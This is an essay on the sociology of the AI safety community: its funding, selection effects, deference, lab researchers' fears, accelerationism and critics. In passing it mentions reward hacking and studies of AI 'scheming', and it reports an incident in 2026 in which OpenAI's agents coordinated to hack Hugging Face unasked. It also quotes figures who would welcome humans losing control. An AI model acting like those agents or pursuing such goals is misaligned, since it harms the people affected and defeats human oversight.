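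Forums and career advisers bring people into AI safety and give them a common vocabulary. Forecasters turn a general worry into dates and probabilities, which make the work seem urgent. Researchers turn it into problems that an engineer can work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which drew on philosophical concerns about AGI to define five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

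Prizes draw effort to questions the sponsor has chosen. For example, Manifund, a funding platform, recently ran an essay contest on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announced the winners, lists "short timelines to AGI" among the reasons to expect the torrent. An entrant could write an excellent essay about institutions without asking whether those timelines were correct.

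Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who often criticise the AI safety community. Their description therefore can't show whether the AI safety community is unusual. Most academic fields also have conferences, prizes, students and favourite problems. A description of institutions also can't show how much any member's estimate of the risk changed after joining.

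The critics' own work went through a similar process. The sociologist Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she assembled the special issue containing Ahmed's paper by asking around for work about power in AI that had not found a publisher. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, was proud of this "supportive" review because earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative about the computing community or too general about people. He may be right that those reviewers were protecting their field. But he is describing a small group with a shared outlook that set up its own review after finding the usual reviewers unsympathetic, and people in AI safety could describe themselves the same way.

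### Eleven hundred people and a few donors

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count by a member of the community, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers. About 600 do technical work and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

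Readers found that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the method misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Someone from a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. The true total could easily be several hundred higher, and it has probably grown since the author made the count in September 2025. The field is still small enough that a few widely read writers can reach nearly everyone in it.

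The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism and formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, reported in 2025 that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer gives no total for the field, so Coefficient's share of the funding is unclear. But it says that a small group of like-minded donors funds many of the training programmes, and that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research.

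Not everyone depends on that circle. The 2025 count includes about 135 people at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and about 110 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Together they are more than a fifth of the total, and the count seems to leave out some of the companies' policy staff. A grant-maker in San Francisco can't end these people's jobs, though they face other pressures.

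Donors can narrow the range of opinion in a field through the projects they fund, even if they never ask anyone to hold a particular view. Applicants learn which projects get money and propose more of them. A researcher who decides that the risk is negligible will find it hard to get a grant to keep studying it, and may reasonably not want one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety sees a similar effect on research topics. He thinks the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is misguided, and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

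Some evidence suggests that funding has a limited effect on belief. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised the field a great deal of money through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed says her team began its study because of what this money might do. Some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Ahmed says the professors thought of the money as just a grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it, so the fund could change what they worked on without changing their opinions. Then FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community fell apart within a year, but the community grew. It evidently survived the loss of one rich donor, although others were still paying.

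Coefficient's money helped pay for a Transformer article accusing the field of groupthink, which is a small piece of evidence that donors will fund criticism. But the criticism doesn't extend to whether the risk is real, and a better test would be whether the same donors pay people to build the strongest case that it isn't.

The next large increase in funding may come from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who sell their shares, and from the new OpenAI foundation. Manifund expects the sums to be unprecedented. More donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient. But many of these donors would owe their fortunes to Anthropic or OpenAI and might be less willing to support people who want those companies to stop.

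### Outside the universities

The computer scientist David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Alignment researchers also stayed away from academia, partly because peer review is slow and people who expect AGI within a few years don't want to spend months on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

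They therefore publish much of their work on LessWrong and on a more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, even a professional alignment researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good material on LessWrong. Hiring can work similarly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". According to Krueger, one reason non-academic safety researchers give for avoiding the usual conferences is that everybody they want to talk to already works with them.

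This is efficient, but it gives outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the result a pilot. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%, though even that would be low for a field whose claims might determine whether a dangerous system goes into use.

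Academics do publish research on AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025, 97.1% of which appeared at venues for machine learning and language processing. Three topics made up 72% of the total: interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended. Almost none of the papers addressed the catastrophic risks that feature in the field's public case. Reviewers therefore examine a lot of safety research, but rarely the argument that AI could kill everyone, which people mostly make and judge on the forums.

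Researchers are also separated by field. *Mind the Gap!* mapped more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that most links were within each field and that connections between the two were fragile. Specialists in most subjects behave this way, but it becomes a problem when each group treats agreement among its own members as confirmation of its views.

### Who joins and who leaves

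A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins or stays, rather than from what they learn there. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere considers selection effects one of the main reasons to distrust very high estimates of AI risk. He himself put the chance of doom at about 10%, and objected to people who put it at 80% by 2070.

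He quotes a discussion among colleagues in his forecasting group, Samotsvety. One of them pointed out that someone whose first reaction to the case for AI risk is that it's nonsense will probably go and do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. The same may be true of neuroscientists who think the required abilities are out of reach, engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect things to be basically safe by default. The people who remain will then agree with one another more than the people who first heard the argument did.

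An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people read about AI risk and estimate the probability of catastrophe, and those with higher estimates are more likely to join the field.

| Estimate of the risk | Readers | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.7% | 57 |

The readers' mean estimate is 5.7%. The share who join is also 5.7%, but only because I set each reader's chance of joining equal to their estimate. The 57 who join have a mean estimate of 26.4%, compared with 4.4% for the 943 who don't. Nobody has changed their mind, learned anything or given in to pressure. If the seven members with the lowest estimates later feel out of place and leave, the mean among the rest rises to 30%.

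These numbers are hypothetical, so they illustrate how selection could create a gap in estimates but aren't evidence that it did. To test that, a researcher would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined and again a few years later, and also follow people who never joined. Comparing the two groups at a single moment can't separate selection from learning. The example also can't show whose estimates are right, since the table would look the same whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. A company that appealed mainly to people with low estimates could just as easily produce a gap in the other direction.

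### Which arguments get made

Selection also affects the arguments, because the people who stay have time to improve them. Sempere describes a small, intelligent community that has spent years producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. One of his colleagues compared this to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists far outnumber their full-time opponents, so a fair-minded visitor will find that the apologists have an answer to every common objection. The colleague added that defenders of evolution, who were right, had a similar stock of answers to creationists. Having ready answers is therefore only weak evidence that a side is correct.

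Sempere paraphrases enthusiasts as saying that each newcomer has a unique reason for rejecting the theory, and that they can convince each one by talking to them individually. An experienced advocate then faces one inexperienced objector at a time, and nobody considers the objections together. Suppose there are ten objections, and each still has an independent 10% chance of being fatal to the argument after the advocate replies. Each newcomer could reasonably give up their own objection, yet the chance that at least one of the ten is fatal would be 65%. Real objections overlap, and few would be fatal alone, so the number only illustrates how advocates could convince every newcomer without showing that the argument is sound.

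A commenter under Sempere's essay, who thinks the risk is very high, replied that people have probably put more effort into arguing against that view, but that this effort has been shallower, the kind needed for a newspaper column or a chat by the water cooler. The commenter also thought the imbalance mattered less than it used to, because the field is now old enough that ten times as much effort on one side might produce the thousandth argument rather than the tenth, and because readers can look at the available arguments themselves.

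That seems a good answer for abstract arguments, most of which have been around for years. It's less convincing for experiments, because new ones keep appearing and the people who run them often expect trouble. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from about 50 years ago. They argued that in both cases a close-knit group risked seeing what it hoped or feared it would see. They take scheming seriously and want more rigorous tests of it.

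Other filters hold back pessimistic claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that some of the best reasons for alarm never get published, because anyone who knew an easy way to build a lethal system would have equally strong reasons to think catastrophe was near and to keep quiet. That may be true, but readers can't weigh an argument they can't see, and it would be unwise to raise their estimate of the risk much because someone claims to have one.

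### Trusting other people's estimates

Deference means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. Everyone has to do this. For example, few people who believe that smoking causes cancer have read the studies. *aog's shortform* describes views on AGI as "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. The post adds that this is not unique to AGI, and that new ideas often need a scene in which a few people invent them and many others develop them.

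Sempere gives an example from his own social circle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by dividing it into steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. This tends to produce low numbers. Four steps at 70% each, for instance, give 24%. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the method is biased because it can hide the many different ways things could go wrong. Sempere thought Soares might be partly right and wanted to give some weight to each view, but he felt social pressure to accept that Soares had settled the matter.

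The commenter who thinks the risk is very high agreed that this would be a mistake. The commenter thought Soares had made a good argument against trusting such calculations in general, but that "debunked" was too strong. Nobody, in the commenter's view, should rule out that AI risk requires several things to go wrong together without looking at the problem. A crowd could easily turn the careful version of Soares's argument into the crude one, because people who defer usually pass on a conclusion without its qualifications.

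Deference also makes it hard to count opinions. If nine people repeat a tenth person's estimate, a listener who treats all ten as independent will be far too confident. Sempere wanted to know what engineers conclude just from working with the most advanced models, but he realised that many of them had already heard the safety community's concerns. A p(doom) quoted in conversation could be either the probability that a particular argument or model gives or the probability a person holds after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. Sempere suggested keeping these two numbers separate.

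He also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their estimates, and he suspects social pressure. He thinks local leaders treat believing that the risk is high and AGI will arrive soon as a sign of being rational, which gives newcomers a reason to be persuaded. The pattern could also arise because people in the Bay Area hear sooner about what new systems can do, or because people who were already becoming more worried are more likely to move there.

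Sempere's most troubling evidence concerns the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. He quotes a co-founder, who later left, as saying that the workshops also had an aim, usually consciously hidden, of making people scared about AI risk in a particular way and possibly recruiting them for work like MIRI's. Sempere had taken part in a related camp for young people, and thinks taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them receptive to strange ideas, true or false. The commenter had attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and found neither dishonest. An instructor at the camp said it had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to correct these problems. Sempere says his impressions date mostly from 2016 to 2019 and may not apply to other groups.

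The same commenter granted that there is some social and psychological distortion inside the community, but argued that there is more outside it, in the opposite direction. The idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and most people feel embarrassed to take it seriously. The commenter needed a long time, and friends to discuss it with, to weigh the arguments without that reaction getting in the way. This is one person's experience, and the commenter acknowledged that Sempere's might be different, but it fits Krueger and Saphra's account of academics, who for years could dismiss the subject without harming their reputations.

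Even if the outside pressure is stronger, it doesn't cancel out the inside pressure, because it discourages people from looking into the subject at all, while inside pressure affects those who have already joined. Stigma can also make the selection effect worse, since only people with strong convictions will put up with it. In the invented example, suppose the subject becomes respectable, so that 5% of the lowest group, 20% of the middle group and still 50% of the highest group now join. The field grows from 57 people to 110, and its mean estimate falls from 26.4% to 16.2%. The average in a growing field could therefore fall simply because people with more moderate views had joined.

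### Fear and sympathy

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post by someone who joined the rationalists in 2011, proposes a mechanism based more on emotion than on argument. The author imagines people who carry distress from early childhood, before they had words for it, and who can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet others like themselves, they confirm to each other that the situation is terrible. This feels a bit like being heard, but nobody has comforted them, so the distress remains and they have to describe the danger in even stronger terms. A friend of the author compared the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

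The author isn't sure that anything like this happens on LessWrong, and says the theory would be hard to disprove if it were wrong. This is a serious weakness, because a critic could use the same theory to dismiss any frightened person, including one in real danger. The author also accepts that the danger from AI is real, but argues that people in pain may describe it in whatever way gets the strongest response, and may reject any talk of their feelings because it seems to minimize the danger.

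The idea is more plausible without the part about childhood trauma. In a group that cares about a danger, a person who sounds alarmed will often get more attention and sympathy than one who sounds calm, so members may learn to sound alarmed. The author thinks the community has used fear as a strategy for about two decades, frightening people into donating money, doing research or frightening others. This makes sense in a short emergency, but the author argues that keeping it up for twenty years exhausts people, and they start to excuse deceit and manipulation. The post contains no measurements, but the author took part in much of this and admits to behaving badly too.

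As a remedy, the post asks readers to reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 arrives and things feel basically as they did when it was written, about two and a half years earlier. The first commenter objected that 2028 is too early, because most people they knew with short timelines thought the years from 2032 to 2037 most likely. A quiet 2028 would therefore be weak evidence against them. The objection is fair, but the author was worried that the date could always be moved later. It is more useful to ask, as the post also does, what people would expect to see if emotion had distorted the predictions, and what they would expect to see if the warnings had prevented the outcome. Anyone with a high estimate of the risk could write down their answer now, before they know what happens.

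## Optimism, inevitability and status among people who build AI

Fear of AI is also common at companies whose main business is making it more capable. At Anthropic, Sun found engineers who mused about a future without work while working 80-hour weeks. Many left several coding agents running overnight so that work never stopped. They insisted that a good future with AI was possible, but often seemed unsure whether it was likely or whether they were helping to bring it about. Many founders and investors in the same city consider this kind of doubt embarrassing.

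### What researchers said off the record

Sun worked for four years as a product manager at the newsletter company Substack, and many of her friends work in AI. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours about a personal project in which she held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading laboratories. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. She asked them for their broad views on AI and how hopeful they were.

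One of her questions was how an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI should prepare for the future. Almost everyone said they had no idea. They called it a scary time and doubted that many jobs would be left. As in her essay on the underclass, their answers differed little by politics. She concluded that the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace jobs on a mass scale within a few years, whatever they think will happen later. She also said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance that AI kills everybody at around 10%.

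It is hard to judge how strong the evidence from these interviews is. Sun hasn't said how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, and nobody else can check the answers. Her New York Times essay drew on more than 50 interviews, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China* in her newsletter, jasmi.news, but that figure includes economists and policymakers, so it isn't the number of people she asked about the teenager. The question may also produce gloomier answers than a request for a forecast would, because someone who is uncertain about the future, rather than pessimistic, also has no good advice to give.

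Sun told the political scientist Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass*, that people at laboratories and investment firms wanted her to write about job losses because their employers restricted what they could say. People without such worries had less reason to confide in a journalist, so her sources may be gloomier than their colleagues. But anonymity probably made them franker. In her essay, Sun says industry sources expressed more extreme concern about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic", so anyone relying on their public statements would underestimate how worried they were.

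Sam Kriss came away with a similar impression. In *Child's Play*, published in Harper's in March 2026, he describes a pervasive new doctrine in Silicon Valley that AI will make some people unimaginably rich and powerful and a lot of others useless. His account gives Sun's some support, but the two may have been listening to the same people, since Noah Smith estimates in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that the whole AI subculture is perhaps a few thousand people.

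Sun believes her sources are sincere but may be wrong about jobs. Many have only ever worked in software, and programming is unusually easy to automate. AI models can train on a huge supply of public code, most of the information a programmer needs is already on the computer, and a machine can check whether a program runs. A salesperson has to go out and persuade people, and in many jobs much of the necessary knowledge exists only in workers' heads. The researchers have watched AI transform their own profession and may be too quick to assume other professions will follow.

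### Reasons for building it anyway

Sun also asked the researchers why they were building something they thought could do so much harm. She thinks they most often cited the size of the benefit. They hoped AGI would cure every disease, make people immortal and make goods so cheap that everyone could live at leisure on a universal basic income, a regular payment to all citizens.

This can be a reasonable gamble for the researcher personally. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon and a 90% chance of lengthening life. The risk takes away four years on average, so the gamble is worthwhile if success adds more than about four and a half years. Someone who expects immortality would accept much worse odds. But this calculation compares AI with no AI. If a slower approach would halve the risk and deliver the same benefits a few years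 later, most people who could expect to survive the wait would do better to choose it. The calculation also leaves out everyone else, who would run the same risk without agreeing to it.

Sun was more disturbed by how many researchers accepted technological determinism, the belief that somebody will build a technology whatever any one person or company does. They reasoned that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well stay and make the product safer. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, have made the same argument in public. Sun quotes their claim that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it.

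They may well be right that one resignation, or even one company's withdrawal, wouldn't stop the others, but that doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Suppose each of five companies continues only because the other four do. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, yet all five could stop together if they had an agreement they trusted, though such an agreement might be very hard to reach.

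Salaries also count against the idea that individuals don't matter. Sun points out that laboratories have offered packages of $100 million to attract particular researchers, which would make little sense if those people were easy to replace. She also gives the example of DeepMind, which was running out of money early on because investors would not back scientists with no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund thought AGI was possible and persuaded himself it was worth betting several million dollars, though his colleague Peter Thiel and others thought the idea was crazy. If Nosek had refused, someone else might have started a similar company later, but even a few years' delay would matter a lot to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

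A determinist can consistently believe that AGI is certain to arrive and that its makers can decide how safe it is. Researchers who join a laboratory to make AI safer need to believe something like this, because otherwise their work would be pointless. But if people inside companies can change how AI turns out, it's harder to explain why regulators, or employees acting together, could not.

Some of the researchers had a simpler motive. If AI was coming anyway, they wanted to own part of it.

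### The permanent underclass

In the 1960s Americans used the word "underclass" for factory workers whom automation had left behind. According to Sun, the new theory is that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour completely. After that, everyone stays in the class they are already in. Employers won't pay a person much more than it costs to rent a machine that does the job equally well, so if the machine costs $5 an hour, the wage will tend towards $5. People who own shares or data centres will get richer, and people who have only their labour to sell will depend on welfare.

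Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now* says that the journalist Kyle Chayka traced much of the "permanent underclass" theory to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor. Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have used the phrase in public. Most people who use it don't mean it literally, and Sun calls it an edgy joke that lets them talk about a real worry.

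The joke is part of a larger slang that Sun catalogued in 2025 in *are you high-agency or an NPC*, on jasmi.news. A "high-agency" person takes initiative and finds a way around obstacles. An "NPC", named after the background characters in video games, keeps the same comfortable job for years and has no idea that AGI is coming. Some start-ups boast of working "996", from 9am to 9pm six days a week. Sun thinks much of this is for show, and compares it to the Protestant work ethic described by the sociologist Max Weber. If the world will soon divide into the saved and the damned, hard work is a way to prove you deserve to be saved.

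The people making these jokes are rich by most standards, but they live near people who are much richer. *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass* (2026) reports a viral post by the investor Deedy Das, who estimated that about 10,000 people from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, while those earning less than $500,000 a year could work their whole lives and never get there. Another investor told Sun that her salary of $180,000 made her "lower class". Some of the anxiety may therefore be about status among neighbours, and that part would exist even if AI stopped improving. When Sun's essay spread on Instagram, many readers replied that America already had an underclass and that they were in it.

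Sun acknowledges that most economists and AI experts don't expect the full theory to come true. Andreessen called it crazy. David George of Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, objected that it ignores the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises demand so much that total use of the resources behind it increases. Cheaper software could then mean more work for programmers. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun replies that people may buy more software without more programmers being needed to write it.

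For example, if each programmer produces four times as much and customers buy three times as much software, employment falls by a quarter. If customers buy five times as much, it rises by a quarter. Sun grants that demand for labour has historically kept up, but thinks AI may learn new tasks faster than people can retrain. If AI needs no programmers at all, extra demand won't bring their jobs back, but she doesn't think AI is close to that point in most occupations. She worries more about the next few years, since even a few million lost jobs could do great harm to the people who had them.

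### How the forecast changes careers

People can act on the theory without fully believing it. A close friend of Sun's, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI laboratories, and that some had chosen their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the laboratories. She often hears young people say that they have to take a particular job to escape the permanent underclass.

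These recruits expect AI to destroy ordinary careers, so they join a laboratory to get shares in it. If their work helps the laboratory build better systems sooner, they help to bring about the future they fear. The new systems also make the forecast more believable to the next group of students, and more of them join. This can continue even if nobody who joins wants the result.

Amodei has written that Anthropic is considering what to do for its own employees, and that it may be feasible to pay people "long after they are no longer providing economic value". Someone who took the prospect of no longer providing economic value seriously may feel that a salary isn't enough protection, even at a laboratory, and would want to own shares.

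Employers can get caught in a similar loop. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, so the cuts may come before they make economic sense. When Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the staff of the payments company Block, its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. Other executives could conclude that investors reward such cuts, whether or not AI can do the work.

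The loop at the laboratories is plausible, but Sun's evidence doesn't show how strong it is. The laboratories pay very well, and a student may accept an offer without expecting AI to end work. Sun concedes that people like money, but says she has heard too many of them mention the underclass to think that money alone explains their choices. A better test would be to follow researchers who had equally generous offers from AI laboratories and other employers, and see whether those who expected mass unemployment were more likely to choose the laboratories. It's also unclear how much each recruit speeds up AI. Some recruits work on safety, and a shortage of computer chips may hold back progress more than a shortage of people.

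The loss of independent critics is less speculative. When a policy writer joins a laboratory, the public loses an independent voice even if the hire doesn't speed up the laboratory's research.

Some people who build AI also care about more than saving themselves. Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars of their own money to nonprofits, including many that work to prevent AI catastrophes. They may still be very rich afterwards, but someone who cared only about staying out of the underclass would have no reason to give so much away.

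### The case for going faster

The accelerationists reject both the fear of extinction and the fear of mass unemployment. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a technology that people own and control "like any other". He dismisses the idea that it could "spring to life" and decide to murder everyone, which he says comes from the movies. According to a summary by SiliconANGLE (2023), he thinks people are afraid anyway because new technologies regularly set off a moral panic, in which true believers, or "Baptists", warn of disaster and "bootleggers" take advantage. The names come from American Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers made money from the ban.

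The point about ownership doesn't rebut the main argument for worrying. Wiener's bottle manufacturer owned the machine that bankrupted him, and MIRI also argues that a machine can do harm without coming to life or hating anybody. Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition is about motives, and it applies equally to opponents of regulation. Some of them sincerely believe in progress, and others, including his own firm, have money in AI companies.

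The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October 2023, adds a moral argument. Andreessen claims that slowing AI at all will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objects that he is attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology. Fortune (2023) asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in medicine, and what he would say about the lives AI could end.

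Andreessen is right that delaying AI could do harm, but a rough calculation shows when delay would still be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived. Waiting a year would then mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Even on these assumptions, someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should agree to wait, while someone who thinks there is no risk should refuse. Andreessen and the people he accuses of murder could therefore value human life equally and still disagree about the size of the risk and whether delay would reduce it.

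The e/acc movement had begun online the year before with a stranger argument, based on thermodynamics. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", thought the universe favoured systems that became better at capturing and using energy. He saw intelligence and markets as such systems and thought people should help them grow. Even if he was right about the physics, it would not follow that people should want this growth. Early e/acc writings expressed no special loyalty to biological life, whereas Andreessen promises that people will stay in charge.

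Sun has met a few prominent people who would not mind if humans lost control. One said at a conference that he was worried about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning people, were still in charge after AGI. Another told her that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. She thinks such views are rare in the laboratories. Still, sorting people only by what they predict is misleading, because these men might largely agree with MIRI about where AI is heading but would call it progress.

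Since 2023 accelerationist ideas have spread well beyond e/acc, which Sun describes as one of several small tribes in Silicon Valley. In 2025 lobbyists for Nvidia dismissed arguments for restricting chip exports as "doomer science fiction", and that August David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Galaxy Brain's *What Do the People Building AI Believe* (2026) attributes Silicon Valley's move to the right partly to its dislike of regulation, which Andreessen had been attacking for years. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted a conversation in which its founders discuss it, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

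### "Doomer" as an insult

Among start-ups and investors, a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be", as Sun puts it in *are you high-agency or an NPC*. A related insult, "decel", is short for "decelerationist" and is meant to sound like "incel", a term for men who resent their lack of sexual success. Sun thinks the insults work because Silicon Valley's many factions agree on three things: technology drives progress, brilliant individuals need freedom from bureaucrats, and markets work better than any other system. Anyone who wants officials to slow AI down seems to oppose all three. Opponents often say doomers would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everybody on the farm.

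The label covers both someone who wants safety tests before a product launch and someone who wants a worldwide ban. A founder who supports only the tests may therefore keep quiet to avoid the insult, and investors will then hear less about moderate concerns.

The insult matters less inside the laboratories. Many researchers there share the same fears, and some of the most admired people in the field, such as Hinton, have given the loudest warnings. Customers also want models that follow instructions, so technical safety work helps the business. Expressing concern about safety makes a founder look weak to investors, but Sun suspects that some laboratory executives have exaggerated their own concern to hire researchers who care about it.

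Status can also reward pessimism, as Sempere suspected it did in the Bay Area's safety community. A young engineer could therefore learn to raise their estimate of AI risk in some social settings and hide it in others.

Sun thinks this affects which jobs young people take. She has noticed more of what she calls "vice signalling", in which start-ups try to look daring by advertising something most people would consider bad. Mechanize, for example, promises to replace all human labour, and Cluely tells customers to "cheat on everything". Fewer impressionable people will go into safety if caution looks embarrassing and recklessness looks brave. Applications to the safety programme MATS have soared, though, so the insult hasn't scared everyone away. It may matter more to people starting companies or looking for investors than to people who want to do research.

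Sun worries more about the effect on independent work. She says many journalists also look down on people who believe in existential risk, in their case because they think such people have fallen for the companies' hype. Senior media people have told her that reporters on Tarbell fellowships, which support journalism about AI, are shills for Anthropic or some eccentric billionaire. In policy circles, reporters have gone looking for staff with links to effective altruism.

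Sun thinks nobody can do credible journalism or policy advocacy about AI while working for an AI lab, because others will rightly see it as marketing. Yet a graduate worried about AI can get a high salary, sympathetic colleagues and respect at a lab, and will probably get less of all three as a journalist or independent policy researcher. Status and money therefore both draw people towards the companies that most need outside scrutiny.

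### Two sides of one coin?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think doomers and boosters agree more than their quarrel suggests. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats a passage from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that calls the two groups "two sides of the same coin". According to the passage, both believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will ultimately be beneficial "if we play our cards right". The comparison below shows whether MIRI, Andreessen and the laboratory researchers Sun describes hold these premises and one more about speed.

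| Premise | MIRI | Laboratory researchers | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be extremely powerful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It could bring enormous benefits | Yes, if people first learn to control it | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody will build it whatever anyone does | No, governments could stop it | Many think so | No, regulation could hold it back |
| It could escape human control | Yes | Many take this seriously | No, people will own and control it |
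| Faster development is better | No | They differ, but most keep building | Yes |

Bender and Hanna are right about power and benefits, but their claim about inevitability doesn't fit MIRI or Andreessen. MIRI campaigns for a halt, which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. Andreessen accuses regulators of murder for preventing useful AI from existing, which makes sense only if regulators can prevent it. The clearest believers in inevitability are the founders of Mechanize and many of the researchers Sun interviewed.

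The claim about autonomy does not hold for Andreessen either, since he expects people to stay in control. This is probably his most important disagreement with MIRI. If he changed his mind, his argument for building as fast as possible would be much weaker, because he could no longer assume that the extra intelligence would work for its owners.

The comparison is still useful, because both stories depend on AI becoming extremely powerful. If it doesn't, it won't kill everyone or make everyone rich, and most people will probably keep their economic leverage. But the premise isn't false just because both sides share it. To show that it is false, Bender and Hanna need evidence about what AI systems can do.

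Critics say the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. Bender and colleagues repeated this in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and recommended an article that rejects the idea that the models "escaped containment". "Nonexistent" is too strong, because the attack showed AI agents coordinating to do something harmful that nobody had asked for, which is part of what MIRI warns about. The attack was still far less serious than human extinction, and people can reasonably object to the phrase "escaped containment", which makes software sound like a prisoner.

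The coin metaphor also makes the remaining disagreement sound superficial, even though no government can both impose the halt MIRI wants and stay out of the way, as Andreessen wants.

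## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Dario Amodei published an essay asking Congress to slow the industry down, and said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. Critics had been saying since September that such warnings are good for business. Some mean only that a warning helps the company, while others mean that the company issues it for that reason.

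### How a warning could pay

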